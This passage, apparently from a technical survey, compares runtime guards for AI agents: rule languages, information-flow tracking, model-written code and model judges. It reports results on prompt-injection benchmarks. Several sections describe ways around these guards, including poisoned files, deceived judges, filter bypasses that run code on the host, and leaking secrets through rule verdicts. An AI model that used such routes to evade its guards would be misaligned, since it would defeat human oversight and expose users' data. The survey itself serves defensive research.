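Agent-C rules usually forbid certain behavior and allow everything else. In *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, the policy describes the sequences of calls the agent may make, and the guard blocks any call that does not fit. A model writes this policy before each task, given only the user's request and the tools' documentation.

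The policies are regular expressions in which tool calls take the place of letters. A full stop means "then", `+` means "or", `*` means "any number of times" and `||` lets two subtasks proceed in parallel, with their steps in any mixture. In this notation, the email policy has two phases:

```
( read_file(path=PREDICATE(is_public)) + send_email )*
.
( read_file + send_email(to=PREDICATE(is_insider)) )*
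```

In phase 1 the agent may read public files and email anyone. In phase 2 it may read any file but may email only insiders, and the expression does not allow a return to phase 1.

Sapien compiles the expression into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. Because a public file fits both phases, the guard tracks both possibilities until a call rules one out.

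| Proposed call | Phases it fits | Verdict | Phases open afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| read `/public/prices.txt` | 1 and 2 | allow | 1 and 2 |
| email the supplier | 1 | allow | 1 and 2 |
| read `/confidential/merger.txt` | 2 | allow | 2 |
| email the supplier | none | block | 2 |
| email a colleague | 2 | allow | 2 |

After the second call, the run could still be in either phase, because it can move from phase 1 to phase 2 at any time. Reading the merger file rules out phase 1, and from then on the policy doesn't allow any email to the supplier.

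A Sapien policy can also store the result of a call and refer to it later. For the December bill, a policy could be:

```
read_file(path="bill-december.txt")@bill
. send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(on_bill), amount=PREDICATE(is_amount_due))
```

The marker `@bill` saves the call and its result, and the two predicates compare the payment with what the file contained. The model can write this policy before anyone has opened the file, which helps because the user's request often contains no account number to base a rule on. But the policy only checks that the account number came from the file, not that it is correct, so if an attacker has replaced the number there, the payment goes to the attacker.

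Storing values makes the automaton more complicated. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of an agent that must forward an invoice from Acme and answer a question from Bob, and begins each subtask by searching the inbox. When the agent makes its first search, the guard cannot determine which subtask the search belongs to, so it tracks pairs of a state and a set of stored values. After two searches, it holds two pairs, which assign the search results to the subtasks in opposite ways. When the agent forwards a message, the guard keeps only the pair in which that message is an invoice from Acme.

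Two further features deal with tasks that nobody can specify in advance. If a user writes "do the tasks on my TODO list", the policy can permit one call to fetch the list and leave a hole after it. Once the list arrives, a model writes a policy for its tasks and Sapien inserts this into the hole. Anyone who can edit the list can therefore change what the agent may do. The other feature is a semantic predicate, a condition that a model checks by answering a narrow question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a given document. An attacker might deceive that model, but the fixed conditions on the tool and the recipient would still apply.

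Sapien's predicates are Python functions, as in AgentSpec. In Sapien, a model writes them, and the guard loads them with Python's `exec`. Tiffany and colleagues point out that formalisms built for static analysis allow little more than tests of equality between values, because richer tests would make the analysis impossible. Sapien evaluates predicates only on actual values during a run, so it can accept any test that Python can compute. However, it gives up both static analysis and the safety of a language that the guard only interprets.

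The security test was unusually strict. For each of 949 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal in AgentDojo, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent and had deceived every semantic predicate. They then checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the goal. Sapien's policies ruled out 93–95% of the attacks, depending on the model, compared with 83–87% for a simple list of permitted tools. The gap was wider on Toolathlon, a benchmark of tasks with dozens of steps, where the attacks misuse tools that the task needs. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien ruled out 65% of those attacks, compared with 32% for the list. These figures do not depend on the agent's resistance to injections, which lowers the attack success rate in most other evaluations.

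Most of the attacks that still succeeded worked through content, such as the wording of a message the agent was allowed to send. In one case, the policy misnamed a parameter and left the real one unconstrained, much like the `recipient` and `recipients` mismatch in NOMOS. Agents completed only 1 to 5 fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with a policy than without one. Some failures came from the model's guesses about data it had not seen. For example, one predicate checked for "London Luxury Hotel" where the database had "London Luxury".

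### From order to information flow: FORGE

The email policy is meant to keep secrets from leaving the company. It relies on order because an email sent after a confidential read might contain a secret. Order is a poor guide to this in a system with several agents. If one agent reads the merger file and another, which has received none of its contents, then emails a supplier, a rule about order across the whole system blocks a harmless email.

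Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, base their rules on dependence. Their guard, FORGE, records every message, tool call and tool result, and links each one to the earlier events that may have influenced it. The rules are in Datalog, a logic language that derives new facts from known ones. With `:-` read as "if" and a comma as "and", the email policy becomes:

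```
Secret(e)  :-  ConfidentialResult(e).
Secret(e)  :-  DependsOn(e, d), Secret(d).
Deny(a)    :-  ExternalSend(a), Secret(a).
```

An event is secret if it is the content of a confidential file or depends on another secret event. The guard blocks an email to an outsider if the email is secret.

Suppose that agent 1 asks for the merger file (e1), the file system returns it (e2), agent 1 sends a summary to agent 2 (e3), and agent 2 proposes an email to the supplier (e4). FORGE's record contains these facts:

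```
ConfidentialResult(e2).    ExternalSend(e4).
DependsOn(e2, e1).         DependsOn(e3, e2).       DependsOn(e4, e3).
```

The evaluator applies the rules in rounds until nothing new appears:

| Round | New fact | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `Secret(e2)` | e2 is the content of a confidential file |
| 2 | `Secret(e3)` | the summary depends on e2 |
| 3 | `Secret(e4)` | the email depends on the summary |
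| 4 | `Deny(e4)` | the email is secret and goes to an outsider |

The second rule is recursive because it defines `Secret` in terms of itself. The same three lines therefore work however many agents handle the information. Without recursion, the writer would need a separate rule for each possible chain length.

Evaluation of a Datalog program always ends, even when its rules are recursive. With n events there are at most n facts of the form `Secret(e)` and n of the form `Deny(a)`. Every round except the last adds at least one of these facts, so there can be no more than 2n + 1 rounds. This argument does not cover the outside functions that FORGE also lets rules call, for example to process text or consult a classifier.

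Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false. If FORGE had failed to record that the email depends on the summary, it would not derive `Secret(e4)` and the email would go out, so the prohibition fails open. FORGE guards against this by recording too many links, treating each model output as dependent on every message in that model's context. Within a single agent's conversation, rules about data flow then give the same verdicts as rules about order, so after the agent has read the merger file, even an email to an outsider about lunch counts as secret.

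Palumbo and colleagues measured the downsides of such caution. They ran two policies on the same engine in AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent. The first, an information-flow policy from earlier work, blocks consequential actions once untrusted content has entered the context. The second, their own provenance policy, checks whether the user requested the particular action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. They also tested a filter in which a model chooses the permitted tools based on the user's request. In the runs below, the harness repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which also provides a mild defence.

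| Guard | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, information-flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The provenance policy allowed almost twice as many tasks as the information-flow policy with nearly the same security. Both ran on the same engine, so the difference came from the policy. FORGE compares less well with the tool filter, which kept more utility than either policy and used far simpler rules. A bank might accept 11 points less utility to reduce successful attacks from 3.1% to 0.9%, but the filter looks like the better choice for an assistant that manages a calendar.

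FORGE's advantages are clearer where several agents need separate permissions. In MALADE, a system of five agents that looks for links between drugs and health outcomes, an agent needs a supervisor's approval for its current session before it queries a US government database of drug labels. Agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs without enforcement, and none in 15 runs with FORGE. The system reached the correct answer in every run under both conditions. A list of permitted tools could not express this policy, because an agent can be allowed to use a tool in one session but not in another.

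### What Cedar, Rego and CEL leave out

Companies already use general-purpose policy languages to decide who may access which data. Three common ones are Amazon's Cedar, Google's CEL (Common Expression Language), and Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent project. Palumbo and colleagues note that systems like Cedar and Rego mainly support decisions based on identity, group membership and the attributes of a resource, which need little or no history. All three restrict what a policy can compute, but in different ways.

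| Language | Leaves out | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | loops, recursion, regular expressions, network access | a solver can check whether a changed policy allows anything new |
| CEL | recursion, side effects, and loops except over a given list | evaluation always ends, and the host program can estimate its cost beforehand |
| Rego | recursion | evaluation over finite data ends, although built-in functions can still send network requests |

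Cedar gives up the most expressiveness and allows the most analysis in return. Its solver check is for the same kind of question as Progent's, a kind that no algorithm can answer for every pair of recursive Datalog policies. Palumbo and colleagues list checks that can run before deployment, such as searching for contradictory or redundant rules, but acknowledge that these are not always complete for recursive policies.

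None of the three languages keeps a record of the agent's earlier calls. They can still enforce the email policy if the harness remembers the confidential read and passes it in as a fact. In Cedar:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
when { context.recipient_is_external && context.confidential_read };
```

This may well be the best arrangement for a company with a few stable policies about sequences. The rules stay easy to analyse, and a programmer only has to write a handful of flags. However, the harness must supply every flag. If `confidential_read` is missing, Cedar reports an error and skips the rule, so the prohibition doesn't apply. Cedar's validator can catch this mistake beforehand by comparing the policy with a declared list of the facts it will receive.

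### The costs of memory, solvers and longer rules

A guard with memory can make mistakes that a guard without memory cannot. Its record has to last as long as the information stays secret. Suppose an agent reads the merger file on Monday, saves a summary to its own long-term memory and emails the supplier on Tuesday. A guard that begins each session with an empty record would allow the email. The record also has to be complete when the guard decides. FORGE waits for its event graph to catch up before it decides, but Palumbo and colleagues warn that a tool that starts several tasks at once can produce messages the graph does not yet contain.

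Memory also gives attackers a way to disrupt work. Under the email policy, an injection that gets the agent to open one confidential file blocks all email to outsiders for the rest of the run. No secret leaks, but the user's task may fail. Tiffany and colleagues say explicitly that Sapien does not aim to prevent attacks that only stop the agent.

Evaluating the rules takes little time in most of these systems. AgentSpec's predicates need one to three milliseconds. FORGE's median was under one millisecond with 32 agents running at once, and Sapien's checks are equally fast unless they consult a model. The delays come from other work:

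- Agent-C, which calls a solver and regenerates rejected calls, increased the average time per task from 333 to 480 seconds with Qwen3-32B.
- Sapien spent 43–100 seconds per AgentDojo task writing the policy, so a whole task took 66–144 seconds instead of 12–62.
- In MALADE, agents had to request approval and try again after FORGE blocked them, which raised the average run from 59 to 67 seconds.

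Policy size can also become a problem. When Sapien combines subtasks that may interleave, it multiplies their numbers of states. Two subtasks with three states each give 9 combined states, and ten would give 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

Rules about sequences are also easy to get wrong. Suppose a company wants the agent to authenticate the customer and then look up the order before it issues a refund. A natural way to write this in Agent-C is to require a lookup before every refund and authentication before every lookup. But this also forbids unauthenticated lookups when no refund is involved, which the company may not have intended. Kamath and colleagues warn that combining `Before` conditions can have this effect.

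Their own recipe for a three-step sequence has a gap in the other direction. They propose to express "first P, then Q, then R" by requiring each of the three pairs to occur in order. Applied to a coding agent that should edit, scan and then publish, the rule would be:

```
Seq(edit, scan)  and  Seq(scan, publish)  and  Seq(edit, publish)
```

Suppose the agent scans, edits, publishes and scans again. The edit comes before the second scan, the first scan comes before publication, and the edit comes before publication. All three conditions hold, yet the agent has published code that it had not scanned. Agent-C would allow the publication when the agent proposed it, because a later scan could still satisfy the condition that the edit come before a scan. A writer who noticed this gap could close it by adding conditions that tie each scan to a particular edit.

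## The alternatives: guards written as program code, and guards that ask a model

AgentSpec and Sapien keep their rules in a small language but leave the harder tests to Python functions. If a model can write those functions, it could also write the whole guard, and several research groups have built systems in which a model does so. Other systems ask a model to read the proposed call and its context and judge whether the policy allows it.

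### The case for code

Suppose a company lets an agent pay an invoice only if the amount equals the sum of the invoice's lines plus 20% tax. The illustrative language cannot express this, because none of its four predicates can add or multiply. In Python it takes three lines:

```python
def allow(lines, amount):
    total = sum(line["quantity"] * line["price"] for line in lines)
    return abs(total * 1.2 - amount) < 0.01
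```

A programmer could add a predicate such as `matches_invoice_total` to a restricted rule language, but somebody has to notice the need first, as Yu and colleagues did when their banking predicates failed on Slack. If guards are written as code, the model that reads the policy can write any check a computer can perform. Supporters of this approach add that software engineers can already make code trustworthy by testing it or proving it correct.

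### GuardAgent: a new program for every check

*GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an early design in which a model receives the safety rules, the user's request and a log of the agent's work. The model writes a step-by-step plan and turns it into a Python program, which the guard runs. When the log already contains the agent's answer, GuardAgent withholds that answer instead of stopping a tool call.

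The model can call functions from a toolbox that people wrote beforehand. In the experiments the toolbox started with two functions, `CheckAccess` and `CheckRules`, so a generated program can be little more than a call to one of them with the right arguments. This is close to a restricted language, but the only restriction is an instruction in the prompt to use the functions provided. Without that instruction, the model tends to invent functions that don't exist.

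Xiang and colleagues compared GuardAgent with a model that judged each case directly. One test had 316 requests by hospital staff for patient data, which their role might or might not allow them to see. The other had 200 web tasks under six rules, such as no car rental without a driving licence. With GPT-4, the reported rates work out to these numbers of errors:

| GPT-4 as the guard | Forbidden hospital requests missed (of 162) | Permitted hospital requests refused (of 154) | Forbidden web tasks missed (of 100) |
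|---|---|---|---|
| Judging directly | 0 | 8 | 35 |
| Writing and running code | 4 | 0 | 20 |

Neither guard refused a permitted web task. The code guard was more accurate overall (98.7% against 97.5% in the hospital and 90.0% against 82.5% on the web), but only the direct judge caught every forbidden hospital request. The code guard was much better at explaining its refusals, identifying every forbidden item in 97.5% of the forbidden hospital requests, compared with 67.9% for the direct judge.

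Xiang and colleagues also describe a model that, when judging a nurse's request directly, wrongly added the diagnosis database to the list of data that nurses may see, apparently because the nurse's question needed it. A program that compares the request with the correct list would not do this.

When Xiang and colleagues removed the relevant functions and the code examples, accuracy in the hospital test fell to 90.8%, and about 6% of the programs still failed to run after debugging. GPT-4 either wrote its own versions of the missing functions or found another way to do the check. Xiang and colleagues see this as evidence that the design can adapt to new requests. The result also supports restricted languages, since the guard worked best when the model had human-written functions to rely on.

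### VeriGuard: a proof before deployment

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have the model write the code before deployment, which leaves time to examine it. Starting from a request in plain language, a model writes a policy function in Python and a contract that the function must satisfy. Three stages follow:

- **Validation.** A model lists ambiguities in the request, and the user resolves them. If no user is available, a model picks the most plausible reading.
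- **Testing.** A model writes unit tests and revises the function until it passes them or runs out of attempts.
- **Proof.** Nagini, a program verifier for Python, tries to prove that the function satisfies its contract. If it fails, the model receives the error and revises the function or the contract.

A contract has a precondition P and a postcondition Q. The notation {P} f {Q} means that if P is true when the function f starts, then f finishes and Q is true afterwards. A contract for a simple payment policy might be:

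```
P:  amount >= 0

    def allow(known_payee, amount):
        if amount > 500:
            return False
        return known_payee

Q:  if amount > 500, the result is False
```

The proof has two cases. If the amount is over 500, the function returns False immediately, as Q requires. If the amount is 500 or less, Q requires nothing. The contract therefore holds for every amount, whereas tests cover only the amounts someone tries.

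But if the model had written `return True` in the last line, the agent could pay up to 500 to anyone, and the same proof would succeed, because Q does not mention payees. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a model writes the contracts and can get them wrong, so the guarantee depends on the user checking them. Yu and colleagues accept that VeriGuard's guarantee is stronger than that of NOMOS, but object that every policy needs a formal contract and that the compiler depends on a large verification system.

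The proof also doesn't cover whether the function's arguments are correct. At run time, another model extracts them, such as the payee and the amount, from the agent's text. Miculicich and colleagues illustrate this step with a request to email "alex@example.com and Dona Jhonson". The extracted recipients are `alex@example.com` and `dona@example.com`, although the request contains no address for Dona. A proven rule about company addresses would then check an address that the model guessed. A guard that takes the recipient directly from the structured tool call avoids this problem.

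Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, whose attacks include direct and indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning. VeriGuard stopped every attack on all four agent models. A plain model judge given the same inputs also stopped every attack, but agents completed fewer tasks with it. With Claude Sonnet 4, for example, they completed 68.3% of tasks under the judge and 85.1% under VeriGuard.

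Some of that lead may come from how VeriGuard responds to a violation. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents completed 44.6% of tasks when VeriGuard only stopped the offending tool call, and 63.3% when it also told the agent which policy the call had broken and prompted it for a new plan. A model judge could also give this feedback.

The proof stage made no visible difference to attack success. Miculicich and colleagues added the components one at a time, and the average attack success rate fell from 53.5% to about 10% with the first version of the policy code and reached zero before the proof stage. The proof may still be useful, since proofs are most valuable for cases that a benchmark doesn't contain, but the good results are evidence for generated and tested code, not for proven code.

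### ToolGuard and CAITLYN: tests instead of a proof

ToolGuard, the system in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025), relies on tests alone. It turns a company's policy into separate guard code for each tool. According to Yu and colleagues, a model writes examples that comply with or violate the policy, and the system derives tests from them and regenerates the guard until it passes. A separate set of 61 hand-written tests is used to score the result.

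Yu and colleagues reply that the generated tests provide assurance only for the cases they cover. A model that omits a clause from the guard may well omit it from the tests too.

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAITLYN*, use observed attacks as tests. CAITLYN screens the text an agent reads and not the calls it proposes, so it is a filter on the agent's context and not a runtime guard. It first runs a set of short scripts that look for known patterns. If none of them reports an attack, a model examines the text. When an attack gets past both, CAITLYN treats it as a counterexample and starts a slower process:

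1. A model receives a profile of the missed attack (its length, keywords, encoding and entropy, a measure of how random the characters look) and proposes up to three new detection skills. A skill can be a script or a prompt for the screening model.
2. A deterministic checker accepts a skill only if it catches every sample of the attack and flags no more than one of five harmless texts.
3. If the checker rejects the skill, the model tries again with the reasons for the failure, for at most five rounds.
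4. A final filter removes skills that are too broad.

CAITLYN runs each script in a separate process with a half-second time limit, no network access and no permission to write files. Model-written code needs these precautions, which are mostly unnecessary for rules in a small interpreted language. If a script crashes, it fails open, meaning that CAITLYN treats the text as harmless. This keeps a faulty script from blocking ordinary work, but it also lets an attacker get past the script by crashing it.

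To test the process, Liang and colleagues wrote 200 new attacks, which hide a changed contact address or download link in otherwise ordinary content. With the original version of CAITLYN, 77.0–79.5% of them succeeded, depending on the agent. After the process added four skills, all scripts, 38.5–39.5% succeeded.

CAITLYN improved less on attacks it had not learned from. It had used half of the 200 attacks to create new skills. In a separate experiment, Liang and colleagues introduced nine attack families one after another and tested detection only on the other half. Detection rose from 16% to 30%, with no increase in false alarms. Some of the new skills caught every held-out attack in their own family, so the process seems to learn particular forms of attack well but not to generalise far beyond them.

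The main experiment used about 2.2 million tokens. Of its 77 runs, 59 produced no acceptable skill. The other 18 produced 24 skills, and the final filter kept four of them. An attacker who could read these four scripts and had five attempts per attack got past them in 38 of 113 cases that they had previously blocked. After one more round of learning, the guard caught all 38, but false alarms rose from 0.4% to 2.0%.

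CAITLYN's results are weak evidence that a guard needs the full power of code. Each of the four scripts combines the same kinds of condition: the text is on one line, its length is within certain limits, its entropy is high and it contains a command that sends downloaded text to a shell. A restricted language with predicates for these properties could express all four scripts with a single `all`. The model did not need to discover most of these properties, since the profile it received already included length, keywords and entropy.

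The four systems use models at different times and check the resulting code in different ways:

| System | When a model writes code | How the system checks the code | What a model still does at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAgent | at every check | it must run without errors | plans and writes the check |
| VeriGuard | before deployment | generated tests and a proof | extracts the arguments |
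| ToolGuard | before deployment | generated tests | nothing |
| CAITLYN | after a missed attack | attack samples and harmless texts | examines texts that the scripts pass |

### The case for judgement

Some policies seem to depend on what an action means. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) distinguishes dangers recognizable from a fixed piece of text, such as a command to delete an entire disk, from dangers that depend on intent. An engineer may run `kubectl get secret` to find out why a program cannot log in, and a thief may run it to steal the password. A list of approved destinations does not always help, because an attacker can upload stolen data to a storage service that the company uses.

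Yang tested how far rules can go by writing an additional set for cloud services and similar systems, using examples of the relevant threats. The added rules raised accuracy on 189 separate test actions from 48% to 56%. Three strong models used as judges scored between 83.6% and 85.2%. The original rules flagged 22.4% of harmless actions, while the three judges flagged between 0% and 6.9%.

The additional rules made no difference in three categories, including database threats, and Yang concludes that no number of rules can cross the boundary between text and intent. Yang's results are less clear-cut, because the extra rules raised accuracy in two other categories that the paper says depend on intent, from 52% to 65% for network traffic and from 36% to 48% for software build pipelines. On 630 actions closer to those the rules were designed for, the rules alone scored 95.4% and the best judge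 alone scored 91.0%.

The argument about identical commands is correct, but it applies to models as well as rules. As with the two identical emails to the supplier, a guard given only the text can't distinguish the legitimate requests from the others. If a fraction p of the requests are legitimate, allowing them all gives an error rate of 1 − p and blocking them all gives an error rate of p, so no such guard can have an expected error rate below the smaller of the two.

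A guard needs more information to do better, and a rule can use that information too if the guard supplies it as a fact, such as that the request for the secret came from a web page rather than the user. Yang's comparison therefore shows that text patterns are a poor basis for some decisions, but not that a rule would fail on the same cases if it had access to where the request came from.

### PolicyGuard: reading the whole conversation

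The case for asking a model is stronger when the missing information is in ordinary language. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) point out in *PolicyGuard* that customer-service policies are largely about what people have said. For example, an airline agent may have to offer insurance, record the answer, summarise the booking and get the customer's agreement before it books anything.

PolicyGuard uses a model, not hand-written rules, to prepare a checklist for each tool that can change data. When the agent proposes a call to one of these tools, a second model reads the conversation, the policy and the checklist. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then passes the call or blocks it with a message about what is missing. A requirement can be that the customer confirmed after seeing the full summary. Yu and colleagues could test this condition only in part.

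Formal systems can approximate such conditions. Kang and colleagues note that FORGE's published airline policy looks for words from hand-picked lists. A list that contains "yes" and "confirm" would miss a customer's "go ahead then" and accept "yes, but what does it cost?"

Kang and colleagues ran each of τ²-Bench's 50 airline tasks four times and counted the tasks that the agent solved every time:

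| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The comparison comes from a competitor of ToolGuard. With 50 tasks, the gains of 6 to 12 points amount to three to six tasks per agent. Several confidence intervals for individual agents include zero, although the combined results support an overall improvement. Most of the gain came from refusals. With PolicyGuard, all three agents refused in every run of the 24 tasks that required a refusal. On the 26 tasks that required a change, GPT 5.4 consistently solved five both with and without PolicyGuard. ToolGuard reduced the number of these tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently solved from 13 to 5 because it blocked too many legitimate changes.

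Kang and colleagues also hid the conversation from the judge, in a version without the checklist. The judge then allowed no changes in any of the 104 runs that required one. When the judge could see the conversation, agents completed 26% of these runs. The model and policy were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the conversation, which supports the point about identical commands.

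Kang and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the airline policy's requirements concern procedure and lie outside the scope of ordinary safeguards. That share overstates how many requirements need a model to check them, because it includes rules about the order of steps and the records an agent must look up first, which Agent-C can express as formulas. The requirements that need a model are those about what somebody said or meant, such as whether a summary was complete.

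ShieldAgent (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) gives the model more structure. According to Yu and colleagues, it extracts rules from policy documents and links them in a probabilistic network, but a model still reasons over them at run time. Kang and colleagues add that its rules can cover sequences of actions and that it was tested only on web tasks, without long conversations with a user. This structure makes it easier to see which rule led to a verdict, but every decision still involves the cost and uncertainty of using a model.

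Another way to improve a judge is to train it. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) use one model to generate requests that might lead an agent to break a policy. They run the resulting tool calls in a simulated environment and train a guard model on the outcomes. Compared with an agent that had the policy in its prompt but no guard, the final version rejected fewer legitimate requests and reduced the attack success rate by 40–44%, leaving it at more than half the unguarded rate.

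### What judgement costs

Yu and colleagues' own version of PolicyGuard made 347 model calls in 250 simulated airline conversations, and the average simulation took 74% longer. NOMOS makes no model calls at run time and decides in microseconds. PolicyGuard saves some time by ignoring the agent's calls that only read data, but an organisation that wanted to keep secrets out of the agent's context would have to check those too.

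Liang and colleagues measured a plain model judge on individual texts. Each inspection took 3.7 to 5.0 seconds and cost $0.0007–0.0008, or about $700–800 per million. For most companies the delay would matter more than the price. CAITLYN's scripts alone took about 0.01 seconds, but they detected only 3% to 48% of attacks, depending on the benchmark.

A judge can write rules that reduce how often it is needed. In Yang's system, when the judge finds a danger that can be recognized by a fixed piece of text, the system adds a rule for that text and stops sending such cases to the judge. In a simulation based on recorded verdicts, the share of actions that went to the judge fell from 50% to 44%. Yang expects a larger drop in ordinary use, where fewer actions are hard to classify than in the test set.

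The choice of model also affects how strict a policy is in practice. Given the same instructions, GPT-5.5 flagged 19.7% of the harmless actions among Yang's 630, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 1.1%. If a provider replaces the model behind a judge, the company's policy may become stricter or more lenient even though nobody edited it. A written rule gives the same verdict as long as the rule and the facts it receives stay the same.

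### A judge that reads the attacker's text

The main security objection is that a judge has to read the material it judges, and an attacker may have written some of it. An injected sentence that makes the agent send money might also make the judge classify the payment as approved by the customer. Debenedetti and colleagues kept models out of AgentDojo's scoring for this reason.

There is little evidence on how often attacks manipulate the judge. The plain judge in VeriGuard's tests stopped every attack, and Kang and colleagues report that PolicyGuard refused as accurately as before in three adversarial tests. The plain judge in Liang and colleagues' experiments detected every attack from AgentDojo, but only 50% of those in SafeClawBench, a benchmark that places the attack in the user's own request. The judge may simply have failed to recognise the attacks it missed, rather than being manipulated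 by them. In most of these benchmarks, the attacks target the agent, so the results provide little evidence about attackers who write specifically for the judge.

Restricting a model judge's output can limit the damage if an attacker deceives it. CAITLYN places the untrusted text between markers and accepts only one line in return, with a verdict and a confidence score, so the worst result is a wrong verdict. GuardAgent is more exposed because its model reads the agent's log and then writes a program that the guard runs. VeriGuard's code is fixed in advance, but an attacker could still try to mislead the model that extracts the code's arguments.

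A guard can also combine rules with a judge that may only make a verdict stricter. An attacker who completely controls the judge then gains nothing beyond what the rules already allow, as with two policy layers that must both approve a call. Yang uses this arrangement for familiar kinds of action, and lets the judge intervene only when its confidence is high enough. On the 630 actions, accuracy rose from 95.4% to 98.3%. The guard missed 0.9% of dangerous actions, down from 6.1%, and flagged no more harmless actions than before.

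The arrangement works less well when the rules are poor. On the 189 less familiar actions, it scored about 78%, versus about 85% for the judge alone, because the judge could not correct the rules' false alarms. Yang therefore lets the judge overrule the rules on unfamiliar actions. This improves accuracy on the test set but gives up the containment, so an attacker who deceives the judge can get a call approved that the rules would have blocked.

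## What interpreting instead of executing prevents

A model that writes a guard's rules will sometimes write a bad one. It may misread a policy, or an attacker may influence it, because the material it learns from often contains text attackers wrote. For example, when Ruan and colleagues' model analyzes runs in which an attack succeeded, its input includes the attacker's text.

Progent, by Shi and colleagues, assumes that the user is honest but that an attacker may control the result of any tool call. A model revises the policy during the task, partly based on those results. To limit exposure to them, a model first decides whether the policy needs an update, seeing only the user's request and the tool call. A model reads the result and writes new rules only if the first step calls for an update. This keeps irrelevant results away from the rule writer, but relevant ones still reach it. For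 example, the user may ask the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email, and an attacker may have written part of that email.

Liang and colleagues treat CAITLYN's store of detection scripts as a trusted part of the system, even though a model adds scripts to it in response to attackers' texts. Their checker tests only which texts a new script flags, so the restrictions on the script's process have to limit anything else it does.

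A cautious designer can therefore assume that an attacker can dictate every word of a model-written rule but cannot change the evaluator, the predicates or the human-written rules.

### What a malicious rule could do

The table compares a rule that the guard executes as Python, in its own process, with a rule in the four-predicate language from earlier.

| Aim of the rule | Executed as Python | Interpreted |
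|---|---|---|
| Read secrets | can read any file or password that the guard can | can test only the call's arguments and the guard's lists |
| Change files or the guard | can do both | impossible, because no predicate writes anything |
| Open a network connection | can send data anywhere | impossible, because no predicate uses the network |
| Run forever | needs one endless loop | impossible, though some kinds of pattern matching can take years |

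Changing the guard is probably the worst of these. Python code can replace functions in the program that runs it, so one rule could disable all the others by replacing the guard's `check` function with one that always returns "allow".

The interpreter limits the reading of secrets but does not fully prevent it, because a verdict can reveal something about the facts behind it. Suppose the guard lets rules test the user's bank balance. A rule that blocks a harmless call if the balance is over 500,000 reveals one bit to anyone who can see whether the call went through. An attacker who could get 20 such rules written in turn, halving the range each time, could find any whole-number balance between 0 and 1,048,575. A guard can prevent this by giving rules only the facts they need.

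### Libraries that ran too much

Dangerous execution can hide in a feature that nobody thinks of as running code. Microsoft (2026) describes a flaw in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model supplied the city, and a search tool inserted it into a line of Python:

```python
lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'
```

The tool then passed this line to `eval`, a Python function that executes text as code. The model was supposed to supply only a city, but an attacker who influenced the model could make it supply text that Python would treat as part of the program. The developers had anticipated this and added a filter that accepted only a single expression, rejected a list of dangerous names and removed Python's built-in functions. Microsoft's researchers bypassed the filter using names that were not on the list, and with a single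 prompt they could start a program on the computer running the agent. The official record, Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26030*, rates the severity at 9.9 out of 10 and lists no known exploitation.

Other developers have executed model-written code openly. According to HiddenLayer's *Exec on untrusted LLM output leading to arbitrary code execution* (2024), a component of LlamaIndex, another agent framework, ran model-written functions. The component's code included a comment warning of "definitely security holes".

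These cases support interpretation over execution, but attackers have also found ways to run commands through interpreters. The developers of the JavaScript library `expr-eval` intended it as a safer way to evaluate mathematical expressions than JavaScript's `eval`. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability in expr-eval JavaScript library can lead to arbitrary code execution* (2025) reports that an attacker could run commands on the host by defining functions in the table of names available to an expression. More than 250 packages depended on the library. The fix limits expressions to a list of safe functions and any others that developers register.

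Smolagents, an agent framework from the company Hugging Face, has a similar history. Its developers wrote their own interpreter for a subset of Python. An early tutorial, Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, says the interpreter performs only predefined operations and caps their number, but is "not watertight". INCIBE's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records an escape through modules and functions that the interpreter permitted. OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) records another through Python's special attributes. Hugging Face's current documentation, *Python code executors*, tells developers not to treat the interpreter as a security sandbox.

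In each of these interpreters, an expression could reach live functions or objects of the host language, and through them the rest of the computer. An expression in the four-predicate language can't reach them, because it handles only text, numbers and lists and can't call a function or look up an object's attributes. The protection therefore comes from the small vocabulary at least as much as from interpretation, and a developer can lose it by adding the wrong predicate.

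Suppose a developer adds the predicate `{"link_works": "url"}`, which fetches a web address to see whether it exists. Checking a rule that uses this predicate sends a request to whatever address the agent's call contains. If an injection has made the agent put a password in that address, the request leaks the password even if the guard then blocks the call. A predicate that opens a file named in the rule would let the rule's writer test the contents of any file the guard can read.

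A general-purpose library can introduce the same problem. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Asteval package* lists a 2026 flaw in asteval, a Python expression evaluator that makes the numerical library NumPy available by default. An expression could use NumPy to read and change the memory of the program evaluating it. The evaluator itself can also have bugs. In another asteval flaw, an expression could raise an error that the evaluator did not catch, and this could shut down the whole application. Such a crash in a guard is harmless only if tool calls cannot run without the guard.

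### Rules that can only block

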